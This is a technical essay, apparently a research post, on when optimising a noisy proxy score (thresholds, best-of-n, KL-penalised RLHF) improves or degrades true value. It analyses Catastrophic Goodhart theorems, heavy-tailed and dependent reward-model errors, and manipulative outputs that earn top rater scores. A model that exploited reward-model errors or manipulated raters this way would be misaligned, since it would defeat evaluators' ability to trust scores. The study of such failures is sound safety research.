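x × [f(s − x) − f(s + x)] ÷ [f(s − x) + f(s + x)]

When f is symmetric and log-concave, this amount is never negative and never decreases as x grows. A less precise error puts more weight on large x, so the expected true value falls further below the score.

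The error doesn't have to be log-concave. Stretching a Student's t error makes it less precise in this sense. So if V is normal and ν is above 1, doubling the error's scale cannot raise the expected true value at any score above the mean, even where the expected true value falls as the score rises.

Two errors can have the same variance without being equally precise. A Laplace error of scale 1 and a normal error with variance 2 have the same variance, but the ratio of the Laplace density to the normal density falls until |x| = 2 and then rises, so neither error is more precise than the other. When the true value V is standard normal, the curves of expected true value against score cross. At a score of 1, the expected true value is 0.50 with the Laplace error and 0.33 with the normal error. At a score of 4, it is 1.00 with the Laplace error and 1.33 with the normal error.

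Adding independent noise to a score can move the expected true value closer to the score. Vaeth gives an example in which a uniform error between −1 and 1 is added to a t error with two degrees of freedom. The sum is not less precise than the t error alone, so the effect occurs for some symmetric, log-concave V and some score.

The conditions on V are also necessary. In one of Vaeth's counterexamples, V has a symmetric density with a small peak at its mean of 1 and a long flat stretch on each side, so it has a single peak but is not log-concave. At a score of 0, a uniform error between −1 and 1 gives an expected true value of 2/15 (about 0.13). A uniform error between −5 and 5 gives 1/11 (about 0.09), which is closer to the score even though the score is less precise. The narrow error keeps the possible true values near the slope of the peak, which pulls their average towards 1, while the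 wide error also averages over the flat part.

Without symmetry, the expected true value can fall outside the range between the score and the mean of V, a result that Vaeth credits to Chambers and Healy (2012). This happens with the two exponential distributions, where the error has mean 1. Subtracting 1 from every score makes the error average zero. An item with an adjusted score of 0.4 then has an expected true value of 0.54, which is higher than both its adjusted score and the mean of V, 0.5.

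Exchanging V and X gives a matching result about the pool of items. If the error is symmetric and log-concave, making the distribution of V more precise around the same mean moves the expected true value closer to that mean at every score. For example, with standard normal error and a pool where V has mean 0, an item that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1 if the standard deviation of V is 1, and 0.4 if it is 0.5.

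## From a single score to a selection rule

The value curve m(s) describes items with one exact score, but thresholds, best-of-n and training on a proxy reward all involve many scores. We therefore need to know how the expected true value of the selected items changes as the selection rule gets stricter.

### Keeping everything above a threshold

The expected true value of items scoring at least t is the average of m over those scores, weighted by how common each score is. If m never falls as the score rises, then raising the threshold from t₁ to t₂ removes items whose average true value is at most m(t₂) and keeps items whose average is at least m(t₂). Therefore E[V | S ≥ t] never falls as t rises.

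An independent error with a log-concave density guarantees this, but a weaker condition is enough. An item with true value v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. Write Ḡ(x) = P(X ≥ x) for the survival function of the error. The density of V among the accepted items is

p(v | S ≥ t) = f(v) Ḡ(t − v) ÷ P(S ≥ t)

This is the earlier formula for p(v | s) with Ḡ in place of g, so the same proof applies. If V has a finite mean and Ḡ is log-concave, E[V | S ≥ t] never falls as t rises. A survival function is log-concave exactly when its hazard rate never falls. Every log-concave density has such a hazard rate, and so do some densities that are not log-concave.

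For example, let the error be positive, with hazard rate 1 up to an error of 1 and hazard rate 3 beyond it. Its density jumps from 0.37 to 1.10 at an error of 1, so the density is not log-concave, but the survival function is. Let V be 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The expected true value drops from 0.31 at a score of 0.9 to 0.20 at a score of 1.1, so someone choosing between two items with these scores should take the one with the lower score. Yet raising a threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the average true value of the accepted items from 0.31 to 0.33, because items scoring above 1.5, which have an expected true value of 0.41, become a larger share of them.

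If V is normal with mean 0, the first shortcut for computing m also gives the threshold average. It says that m(s)h(s) = −σ_V² h′(s), and integrating both sides over scores above t gives

E[V | S ≥ t] = σ_V² h(t) ÷ P(S ≥ t)

When V is normal, the average true value of items scoring at least t is the variance of V times the hazard rate of the score at t. If V and X are both standard normal, items scoring at least 4 have an average true value of 2.21. If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with ν = 3, the hazard rate is about 3/t at high thresholds, so items scoring at least 100 have an average true value of about 0.03.

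The same formula shows that raising a threshold can lower the average true value of what is accepted, even when all tails are light. In the earlier example of harsh and generous examiners, whose errors cluster around −3 and 3, a threshold of −2.5 accepts 66% of the papers, with an average true value of 0.24. Raising the threshold to 0 accepts only half of the papers, and their average true value falls to 0.02.

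Some filters keep low scores, such as one that discards outputs with high estimated harmfulness. If V is the true harmfulness, the density of V among the outputs that pass is proportional to f(v)G(t − v), where G(x) = P(X ≤ x). A stricter filter therefore never raises the expected harm if G is log-concave. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024), a paper on allocating goods, uses the fact that a log-concave density gives both a log-concave G and a rising hazard rate. If the error's density g decreases from the error's smallest possible value, G is log-concave because g/G falls as x increases, but the hazard rate may not rise. A Pareto error has such a density, so it is safe for a filter that keeps low scores, even though it can cause collapse under a rule that keeps high ones.

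### Best-of-n

If the winning candidate scores s, its expected true value is m(s), so the winner's expected true value is the average of m over the distribution of the winning score. With n independent candidates, the probability that the winning score is at most s is H(s)ⁿ, where H(s) = P(S ≤ s). This probability falls as n grows, which shifts the distribution of the winning score upward. So if m(s) never falls as s rises, adding candidates cannot lower the winner's expected true value.

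With standard normal V and X, the winner's expected true value is about 1.09 for n = 10, 1.77 for n = 100 and 2.29 for n = 1,000. The expected winning scores are twice as large. With Laplace error of scale 1, the winner's expected true value never exceeds 1, the height of the plateau in m.

The weaker condition for thresholds, that E[V | S ≥ t] never falls as t rises, is also enough to ensure that the winner's expected true value in best-of-n never falls as n rises. If scores have no ties and the second-highest score is t, the winner is a random item from among all those scoring above t, so its expected true value is E[V | S ≥ t]. The second-highest score shifts upward as n grows, so under this condition the winner's expected true value can't fall. In the example with the jump in hazard rate, drawing more candidates therefore never lowers the winner's expected true value, even though m drops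 between 0.9 and 1.1.

This argument assumes that all candidates have the same error distribution. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) studies a choice among items with different noise levels. Picking the highest score can then be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible policy, even if the hazard rate of the true values never falls and few items are very noisy. Subtracting a fixed multiple of each item's noise level from its score does not fix this.

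### Training with a KL penalty

Instead of choosing among finished outputs, developers can train the model to produce high-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to raise its expected score from a reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model produces it with probability π(y), the divergence is

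D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The same measure applies to the simpler rules. A threshold rule has a divergence of −log P(S ≥ t), so keeping the top 1% gives 4.6 nats. Best-of-n multiplies the density of each score by nH(s)ⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning scores gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. OpenAI notes in a post on Goodhart's law that best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats. In settings such as summarisation, its researchers typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

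KL-regularised training maximises

E_π[S] − β D(π‖π₀)

where β is the price of one nat in points of score. Let Z be the average of exp(S/β) over the original model's outputs. If Z is finite, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(S(y)/β) ÷ Z

To see why, substitute this formula into D(π‖π*) and rearrange:

E_π[S] − β D(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*.

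Now suppose that V and X are independent among the original model's outputs. Since S = V + X, the weight exp(S/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). The optimal policy therefore reweights V and X separately, which leaves them independent. Its expected true value is

E*[V] = E[V e^(V/β)] ÷ E[e^(V/β)]

where the averages on the right are over the original model's outputs. The error has dropped out of the formula. Differentiating with respect to 1/β gives the variance of V under the optimal policy, so E*[V] rises as β falls. This holds for an error of any shape, as long as the exponential averages of V and X are finite. Even the two examiners' errors are harmless here. The policy's weights rise smoothly across all scores, so it never has to make the sharp cut that caused the trouble with a threshold.

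The error still affects the cost, because part of the divergence goes to raising X. With standard normal V and X, the optimal policy has an expected true value of 1/β and a divergence of 1/β² nats, half of which it spends on the error. Best-of-n does almost as well at the same divergence:

| n | Divergence (nats) | E[V], best-of-n | E[V], optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
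| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 2.43 |

### When the penalty is too small

Z can be infinite even when the error is log-concave. For example, with Laplace error of scale b, the average of exp(X/β) is finite only if β is greater than b. As β falls towards b, E*[V] approaches the same limit that m approaches at high scores.

Once β is b or less, the objective has no maximum. Consider a policy that behaves like the original model 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks an output whose error is above T. It raises the expected score by 0.001(T + b), and its divergence is at most 0.001(T/b + log 2). If β is below b, the gain grows faster with T than the penalty, so the objective can be made as large as one likes. The expected true value doesn't change at all, because the policy selects only on the error. (At β = b, another policy makes the objective grow without limit, but only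 logarithmically in the largest error it uses.)

A fixed limit on the divergence avoids this problem. For Laplace error, every limit has an optimal policy that corresponds to some β above b, and that policy's expected true value rises towards the plateau as the limit increases.

With heavy-tailed error, a limit on the divergence doesn't help either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can reach any expected score with an arbitrarily small divergence. For example, suppose the error has a t distribution with ν = 3, and a policy gives an extra probability of one in 100,000 to outputs with errors above a million. This raises the expected score by about 15 points with a divergence of less than 0.0005 nats. If the error is independent of V, the expected true value stays the same.

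A real language model has finitely many outputs up to a given length, so its scores are bounded and an optimal policy always exists. But that policy may depend heavily on a few outputs with enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests one remedy, capping the factor by which training can raise the probability of any output. With a cap of k, the policy with the highest expected score multiplies the probability of the top 1/k of outputs by k. This is a threshold rule, so the results for thresholds apply.

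### Three different guarantees

Independence alone guarantees that the items above a threshold are no worse on average than unselected items:

E[V | S ≥ t] ≥ E[V]

The proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to the 2023 LessWrong essay, fixes the error at some value x. The accepted items with that error are those with V ≥ t − x. Cutting off the lowest values of V cannot lower its average, so the expected true value of these items is at least E[V]. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average over the errors of the accepted items.

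The argument from the second-highest score extends this guarantee to best-of-n. Collapse is therefore the worst possible result of extreme selection when the error is independent of the true value. But the guarantee does not cover an item with a particular score. In the example of the two examiners, a paper scoring exactly 1 has an expected true value of −1.56, although the average for all papers is 0.

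A log-concave error gives a stronger guarantee, because the expected true value of the selected items never falls as a threshold rises or as n grows. This rules out collapse unless V is constant, because some threshold gives a positive gain and raising the threshold further cannot undo it. (If no threshold gave a gain, Ḡ(t − v) would have to be the same for all possible true values v at every t, but a survival function falls from 1 to 0.)

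Neither guarantee implies that the gain continues without limit. It does so for every V with a finite mean and no upper limit only if the error's tail is lighter than exponential. The following table compares four error distributions when V is standard normal.

| Error | E[V given S ≥ t] never below E[V] | Never falls as t rises | Grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
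| Laplace, scale 1 | Yes | Yes | No, it levels off at 1 |
| Normal mixture, means −3 and 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | Yes | No | No, it returns to 0 |

### The conditions for collapse and for unlimited gain

Kwa and colleagues prove three theorems about these limits. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞, provided V and X are independent:

- V has a finite mean.
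- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) ÷ P(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution as X.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

The second condition means that when two errors have a very large sum, usually only one of them is large. It implies that Ḡ(t − v)/Ḡ(t) tends to 1 for every fixed v. At a high threshold, items with ordinary true values therefore all have almost the same chance of passing, and the distribution of V among accepted items approaches the original one. The rest of the proof shows that unusually large true values contribute too little to change the average. A moderately large V combined with a moderately large X is much rarer than a single huge error, and the third condition makes a huge V rare enough to ignore.

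That third condition has to be strict because a few huge true values can dominate an average. Suppose V and X are Pareto with indices 3.5 and 3. At a threshold of 10,000, only about 1% of accepted items are accepted because their true value is huge. Their true values average about 14,000, which adds about 140 to the overall average. As the threshold rises, the share of these items tends to zero and a typical accepted item is no better than an unselected one, but the expected true value of accepted items grows without limit.

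A log-concave error cannot meet the conditions of Theorem 5, because it cannot be subexponential. Its survival function Ḡ is log-concave, so the ratio Ḡ(t − 1)/Ḡ(t) never falls as t rises. The ratio exceeds 1 somewhere, so it cannot tend to 1, as a subexponential error requires. For exponential error with rate 1, for example, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) ÷ P(X > x) is 1 + x, which grows without limit instead of tending to 2 as it would for a subexponential error.

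Theorem 5 describes a limit, but a decline can begin at moderate values of n. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with independent V and X. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in scores came from the true value. With normal error, the winner's true value kept rising. With log-normal or Student's t error, it started to fall when n was around 100 or 1,000 in five of six combinations, and in the sixth it peaked near the end of the range. With Lévy error, which has a far heavier tail and infinite variance, selection never produced a significant gain.

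Theorem 6 gives the conditions for unlimited gain from a threshold. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and

Ḡ(t + 1) ÷ Ḡ(t) → 0 as t → ∞

then E[V | S ≥ t] → ∞. The proof takes any level c and compares accepted items with V below c to those with V above c + 1. The ratio of the first group to the second is at most

[Ḡ(t − c) ÷ Ḡ(t − c − 1)] × [P(V < c) ÷ P(V > c + 1)]

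The first factor tends to zero, so items below c become a negligible part of the selection. Independence guarantees that their average true value is at least E[V | V < c], so the amount by which they can lower the overall average also becomes negligible. The average true value of all accepted items therefore eventually exceeds c, however high c is.

Normal error meets this condition, but Laplace error does not, because its ratio stays at e^(−1/b). When the error has an exponential tail, the outcome depends on V. In the earlier example of two exponential distributions, m levelled off when the error had the heavier tail and grew without limit when V had the heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of open reward models were consistent with light tails. This makes collapse less likely but does not rule out a decline at moderate scores.

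### What "light-tailed" has to mean in Theorem 4

Similarly, Theorem 4 states that in KL-regularised training, if V and X are light-tailed, V is unbounded and S has a continuous distribution, then E*[V] → ∞ as β → 0. The theorem also requires V and X to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion but omit from the formal statement.

Their definition of light-tailed includes exponential tails, and the theorem fails with such tails. For example, let V be standard normal and let X be an independent Laplace error of scale 1. All the stated conditions hold, but E*[V] approaches only 1 as β falls to 1. No optimal policy exists when β is 1 or less, so the limit as β goes to 0 does not exist.

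The proof in the appendix misses this because it reweights outputs by exp(S/β) without showing that the average weight Z is finite. Its last step also assumes what the theorem was supposed to prove. It bounds E*[V] from below by an expression containing half of E*[V], then assumes that half is infinite in the limit.

The theorem holds under a stronger condition. Suppose V and X are independent and that the averages of e^(λV) and e^(λX) are finite for every positive λ, which requires upper tails lighter than every exponential. Then the optimal policy exists for every β, and under it V has a density proportional to f(v)e^(v/β). As β falls to zero, this density concentrates on the highest possible values of V, so E*[V] grows without limit if V has no upper limit. This proof doesn't need S to have a continuous distribution.

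### Noise that makes a stricter threshold worse

Economists have studied the same failure in hiring, lending and publishing. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, point out that a stricter threshold can lower the average quality of accepted items only if the monotone likelihood ratio property fails. In their example, a journal editor relies on referees' grades. Of the submitted papers, 10% deserve a C+, 40% a B−, 40% a B+ and 10% an A−. The referees are right 80% of the time, and otherwise give a grade two steps too high or too low with equal probability.

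If the editor accepts papers graded A− or better, their average true grade is about 6.7, on a scale where B+ is 6 and A− is 7. If she accepts only papers graded A or better, the average falls to 6.2. No paper deserves an A, so a referee must have overrated every paper accepted under the stricter rule. Most of these are B+ papers, because B+ papers are more common.

The drop can be much larger. Let V be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the score is exactly right 99% of the time and otherwise 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. A threshold of 0.9 gives an average true value of 0.93. A threshold of 1 accepts only items whose score is 1 too high, so the average is 0.5, the same as for unselected items. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for every bounded, non-constant V, there is some symmetric, independent noise for which a lower threshold can be nearly as good as perfect selection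 while a higher one is no better than random choice.

Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, constructs a single noise distribution that makes a stricter threshold worse for every non-constant V between 0 and 1. The error is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 2/3, and exactly 2 with probability 1/3. An item with true value v then passes a threshold of 1 with probability 1/3 + 2v/3, so better items are more likely to pass. It passes a threshold of 2 only if the error is 2, which has probability 1/3 regardless of v, so the stricter threshold selects at random. If V is uniform, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers the average true value of the selected items from 0.58 to 0.50. The probability that a selected item's true value exceeds any given bar between 0 and 1 also falls. Rescaling the noise gives the same result for any other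 bounded range of V.

For some common errors, the reversal holds for all sufficiently high scores. Heinsalu shows that if V is at most b and the logarithm of the error's density bends upward beyond some point x*, then among scores above b + x*, a higher score shifts the distribution of V downward. This is the four-point inequality with its direction reversed. For Student's t error, the upward bend begins at √ν, so if V lies between 0 and 1 and ν = 4, the expected true value falls as the score rises above 3. The logarithm of the error's survival function bends upward over the same range, so raising a threshold above 3 also makes the selection worse.

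Low thresholds avoid this problem. Lagziel and Lehrer show that raising a threshold is safe for any independent, bounded error if the new threshold is at most E[V] plus the lowest possible error. Every newly rejected item then has a true value below E[V], while the remaining items have an average true value of at least E[V]. For example, if errors lie between −1 and 1, the threshold can safely rise to one point below the average true value, whatever the shape of either distribution.

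## When the error depends on the true value

Log-concave error guarantees that the expected true value rises with the score only if the error is also independent of the true value. Independence fails if, for example, a rater is more lenient with weak candidates or less consistent with strong ones. The expected true value can then fall as the score rises, even when every density is normal. Selecting only the highest scorers can also do worse than choosing at random, which cannot happen under independence.

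### A condition that allows for dependence

The proof for the independent case used the same error density g for every true value. Now let that density vary, and write g(x | v) for the density of the error among items with true value v. The joint density of V and X is h(v, x) = f(v) g(x | v). Write it as h = exp(−φ). In their 2017 paper, Saumard and Wellner show that for smooth densities m never falls if

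∂²φ/∂x² − ∂²φ/∂v∂x ≥ 0 for all v and x

The first term equals −∂²log g(x | v)/∂x², which measures how strongly the log density of the error bends downward at a given true value. If the error is log-concave at every true value, this term is never negative. The second term, including its minus sign, equals ∂²log g(x | v)/∂v∂x and measures how the error depends on the true value. It is positive where a higher true value makes larger errors relatively more likely, and negative where it makes them relatively less likely. Under independence it is zero, and the condition reduces to the original one. A strongly log-concave error can offset some negative dependence, and positive dependence can make up for some lack of log-concavity.

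The reason is nearly the same as before. Among items with score s, V has a density proportional to h(v, s − v), and differentiating its mean gives

m′(s) = Cov(V, −φ_x(V, s − V) | S = s)

where φ_x is the derivative of φ with respect to the error. As v rises with the score fixed, −φ_x(v, s − v) changes at the rate ∂²φ/∂x² − ∂²φ/∂v∂x. If that rate is never negative, the slope is a covariance between two non-decreasing functions of V, so it is not negative either.

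The condition is not necessary. Saumard and Wellner's formulas imply that m′(s) is a weighted total of this rate over all pairs with v + x = s. The weights are never negative and are largest where v equals m(s), so the expected true value may still rise with the score if the condition fails only where v is far from m(s).

The edges of the distribution can also help. One of their examples has density 1 + θ(1 − 2v)(1 − 2x) for v and x between 0 and 1, and they state that Efron's conclusion holds if and only if θ ≥ 0. The "only if" is wrong. With θ = −1, the condition fails throughout the interior of the square, but for v ≤ s ≤ 1 direct integration gives

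P(V ≤ v | S = s) = [v − v² + 2v³/(3s)] ÷ [s − s²/3]

This probability falls as s rises, so V shifts upward. Symmetry extends the result to scores above 1 and to X. A higher score here also raises the largest or smallest possible true value, and the condition on φ does not account for this effect.

Pellerey and Navarro give a version that needs no smoothness. Let k(s | v) be the density of the score among items with true value v. They prove that a higher score shifts relative likelihood towards higher true values, for every pair of values, exactly when

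k(s₁ | v₁) k(s₂ | v₂) ≥ k(s₁ | v₂) k(s₂ | v₁) for all s₁ < s₂ and v₁ < v₂

This is the four-point inequality with k(s | v) in place of g(s − v). It no longer contains the error, so it also applies to scores that are not naturally described as a true value plus noise. The inequality holds if h is log-concave in x for each v and the dependence term is never negative. In *Note on Efron's Monotonicity Property Under Given Copula Structures*, Ortega-Jiménez, Pellerey and colleagues give further sufficient conditions in terms of the variables' separate distributions and the copula, the function that joins those distributions into a joint distribution.

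### When the average error depends on the true value

The simplest kind of dependence is a bias that varies with quality. Let X = b(V) + Z, where Z is independent of V and has a log-concave density. An item with true value v then has a typical score of v + b(v) plus the independent noise Z. Saumard and Wellner's condition becomes

1 + b′(v) ≥ 0

unless the log density of Z is a straight line, in which case the condition holds anyway. A bias against good items is therefore harmless as long as it takes away at most one point of score for each extra point of true value. A rater who gives excellent work only half the extra credit it deserves still ranks items correctly on average.

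The bias can exceed this limit when true value and error draw on the same limited resource. Suppose an author splits ten hours between researching a proposal and polishing it. Each hour of research adds one point to the true value V, and each hour of polishing adds two points to the error X. Then X = 2(10 − V) and the score is S = 20 − V, so the proposals with the highest scores have the lowest true values.

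If V and X are jointly normal with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the average error at true value v is (ρσ_X/σ_V)v. The value curve is a straight line with slope

Cov(V, S) ÷ Var(S) = (σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_X) ÷ (σ_V² + 2ρσ_Vσ_X + σ_X²)

The expected true value falls as the noisy score rises exactly when ρ < −σ_V/σ_X. This requires the error to have a larger standard deviation than the true value, since a correlation cannot be below −1.

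Let σ_V = 1, σ_X = 2 and ρ = −0.6. The slope of expected true value against score is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08, even though V, X and their joint density are all log-concave. Items in the top 1% by score have an average true value of −0.33, and those in the top one in a million average −0.61. Best-of-n with 1,000 candidates gives an average of −0.40. This is worse than collapse because the average keeps falling, slowly but without limit, as selection gets stricter.

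Training with a KL penalty has the same problem. For jointly normal V and X with mean 0, the optimal policy has an expected true value of Cov(V, S)/β, which here is −0.2/β. Reducing the penalty β therefore lowers the expected true value.

Pellerey and Navarro apply their results to a device whose reading is a signal plus several noises, all jointly normal. The device fails when the true signal is below zero. They show that the probability of failure never increases with the reading if the noises' covariances with the signal sum to at least zero. The slope formula gives a weaker requirement, that the sum be at least −σ_V². When the sum equals −σ_V², the reading carries no information about the signal.

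Negative correlation is not always a defect. Suppose an evaluator reports the expected true value given everything it has observed, so that m(s) = s. The score then varies less than the true value unless the evaluator is perfect, and

Cov(V, X) = Var(S) − Var(V) < 0

The error of such an evaluator is uncorrelated with its score but negatively correlated with the true value. It underrates exceptional items because its evidence is incomplete. We should therefore not expect V and X to be independent when the estimate is good.

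### Exponential terms that fail and Pareto terms that succeed

Checking V and X separately does not settle the matter when they are dependent. Pellerey and Navarro illustrate this with Gumbel's bivariate exponential distribution, in which

P(V > v and X > x) = exp(−av − bx − γvx), for positive v and x

V and X each have an exponential distribution, with rates a and b, so both are log-concave. The last term makes it less likely that both are large. The paper sets a = b = 1 and γ = 1/2 and compares scores of 1 and 2. It correctly states that the likelihood ratio property fails for these scores, but it is wrong that the two survival functions of V cross, which happens only at higher scores. For example, the probability that V exceeds 1 falls from about 62% at a score of 3 to 51% at a score of 10. The expected true value still rises with the score, because V and X enter symmetrically and so m(s)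 = s/2.

That protection is lost when the rates are unequal. Let V have rate 2 and the error rate 1, as in the earlier example where m levelled off at 1, but set γ = 1. The expected true value is then about 0.71 at a score of 2, 0.31 at 5 and 0.10 at 10. As the score grows, it tends to zero, the lowest possible true value, even though the average for all items is 0.5. This happens because either the true value or the error must be small at a high score, and it is nearly always the true value.

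Positive dependence can help terms that are not log-concave. Pellerey and Navarro's bivariate Pareto distribution has

P(V > v and X > x) = (1 + αv + βx)^(−1/γ), where α, β and γ are positive constants

(This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) You can produce the distribution by giving each item a random scale that multiplies both its true value and its error. For example, some research projects might be larger than others, with more at stake and more room for misjudgement. The true value and the error both have heavy tails, but whenever α ≥ β, a higher score shifts the whole distribution of V upward.

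Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 1/2. At high scores, m(s) is close to 2s/7, and every quantile of V grows in proportion to the score. If V and X were independent but kept the same separate distributions, about four in five items with an extremely high score would have ordinary true values. Here V and X share a scale, so a huge error usually comes with a large true value.

### When the spread of the error depends on the true value

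An evaluator can be unbiased at every true value and still be noisier for some items than for others. Suppose the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ(v), where τ is smooth. Saumard and Wellner's condition becomes

1 + 2xτ′(v)/τ(v) ≥ 0

The condition fails for large positive errors if τ falls as v rises, and for large negative errors if τ rises with v, so it holds for every error only if the noise level is constant. Noise that increases with quality is mainly a problem at very low scores, where a good item may have landed because of a large negative error. If noise decreases with quality, the problem is at high scores, which mediocre items can reach by luck but good ones cannot.

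In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Items outside that range are therefore scored perfectly, which one might expect to improve selection.

To compute m at a score s above 1, combine two groups of items. Those with V = s and no error contribute the standard normal density at s. For those in the middle range, multiplying the densities of V and X gives a normal density for V with mean s/5 and variance 0.8, cut off at −1 and 1, and a total weight equal to

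(density at s of a normal with variance 5) × (probability that a normal with mean s/5 and variance 0.8 lies between −1 and 1)

At a score of 1.5, the exact scores carry 56% of the weight and m is about 0.89. At a score of 3, they carry only 9% and m is about 0.45. The curve reaches its minimum of about 0.29 near a score of 4. Raising a threshold from 1.5 to 3 cuts the average true value of the accepted items from 0.70 to 0.34.

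The average true value of accepted items tends to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. They correctly assume that nearly every item with a very high score comes from the middle range. But within that range, the likelihood of a true value v relative to a true value of 0 is proportional to e^(sv/4 − v²/8), so values near the top become increasingly likely as the score s rises. The value curve climbs back to 0.56 at a score of 10 and approaches 1 at higher scores.

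The correction changes the interpretation of the example but not its purpose. The example still shows that an error can be unbiased and light-tailed at every true value without producing the unlimited gain that the paper's Theorem 6 guarantees under independence. This is true whether the limit is 1 or 0. The example does not show collapse, since even the most extreme selection leaves accepted items better than average.

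Moving the noisy range is enough to make selection harmful. Let V be standard normal again, and let the error have variance 4 when V is below −1 and be zero otherwise. A threshold of 2 accepts about 3% of items, with an average true value of 1.5. A threshold of 4 accepts about one item in 1,800, with an average true value of −1.0. An item without error needs a true value above 4 to pass this threshold, and such items are rarer than bad items with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches −1.

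### Unbiased evaluators that choose worse than at random

The decline can also be unlimited when the errors are unbiased. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a construction in which the worst plans receive the largest errors, upward or downward with equal probability. The upward errors give bad plans the highest scores, while the downward errors do not affect the selection because a bad plan with a low score is rejected anyway.

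Here is one version. Let V have the density ½e^(−|v|), with mean 0. Plans with positive true values receive exact scores. A plan with true value −u, for positive u, receives an error of either +(u + eᵘ) or −(u + eᵘ), each with probability 1/2. The average error is zero at every true value, and the upward error gives the plan a score of eᵘ. For a threshold t above 1, there are two kinds of accepted plan:

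| Accepted plans | Probability | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| V ≥ t, scored exactly | ½e^(−t) | t + 1 |
| V ≤ −log t, with an upward error | 1/(4t) | −log t − 1 |

As t rises, the probability of the good plans falls exponentially, while that of the bad plans falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average true value of the accepted plans falls without limit as the threshold rises. It is 0.27 at a threshold of 1, −3.3 at 10 and −5.6 at 100.

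The errors in this version are enormous, but the problem can still happen when their variance is at most 1 at every true value, which the appendix leaves as an exercise. In one example, a plan with true value −u has the same upward error as before, x = u + eᵘ, but with probability 1/(1 + x²), and an error of −1/x the rest of the time. The error then has mean 0 and variance 1. Bad plans pass a high threshold t with probability about 1/(6t³), which is still far larger than ½e^(−t). The average true value of the accepted plans again falls without limit, roughly as −log t.

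### How realistic is independence?

The argument against independence is that proxies tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and to fail differently there. Smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world filled with artificial faces. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually good evidence of its quality, unless the proposal contains skilled psychological manipulation. Errors like these are concentrated among unusual outputs rather than spread equally across all items, and hard selection is especially likely to find those outputs.

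Suppose ordinary outputs have a true value V and an error X that are independent standard normals, but one output in 10,000 is manipulative, with a true value of −3 and a score that is normal with mean 8 and variance 1. Best-of-n with 100 candidates gives an expected true value of about 1.7, almost the same as without manipulation. With 10,000 candidates, the sample contains a manipulative output 63% of the time, and that output nearly always has the highest score, so the expected true value falls to about −0.9. A test on a few hundred random outputs would probably find nothing wrong.

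Independence between the true value and the error is defensible as a first approximation. Some features of a proposal raise its rating by making it better, such as a solution to a difficult technical problem, while others raise the rating without improving the proposal, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone. If the two kinds of feature occur independently and their effects add up, then the true value and the error are independent and add up to the rating. An extreme error is also likely to come from something specific to the rating process, such as a trick that makes the rater enter a very large number, which need not affect the proposal's quality much.

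This defence is weakest when the two kinds of feature compete for limited space or effort, as in the example of the author with ten hours. It is also weak when the features that deceive a rater are themselves harmful.

A proof that assumes independence can show that selection may become useless even when nothing links high errors to low quality. That warning is useful even if independence is not a realistic assumption for every evaluator. Efron's theorem instead guarantees that a higher score means a higher expected true value, so anyone who relies on it needs independence, or one of the conditions that can replace it, to hold for the actual scores. *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the independence assumption and studies how the coupling between a proxy and its goal affects the outcome.

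Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate independence. The reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, yet earlier experiments found that true value eventually declined under optimisation. They think dependence explains the decline, and argue that light-tailed, independent errors would have prevented it. This does not follow for best-of-n, where independent, light-tailed errors can still cause a decline if they are not log-concave, as in the example of the harsh and generous examiners. Dependence remains a plausible explanation, since optimising for a high error may favour features that people actively dislike. Kwa and colleagues suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that optimising for very high scores would not make outputs worse.

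## Testing the assumptions on reward models

There is no formula for a reward model's errors, so one has to judge Efron's conditions from data. The relevant data are scores alone, scores paired with gold rewards, and the gold rewards of best-of-n winners. Each kind can show that the conditions fail for a given reward model, but none can show that they hold, because any finite sample can miss sufficiently rare errors.

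### What scores alone can refute

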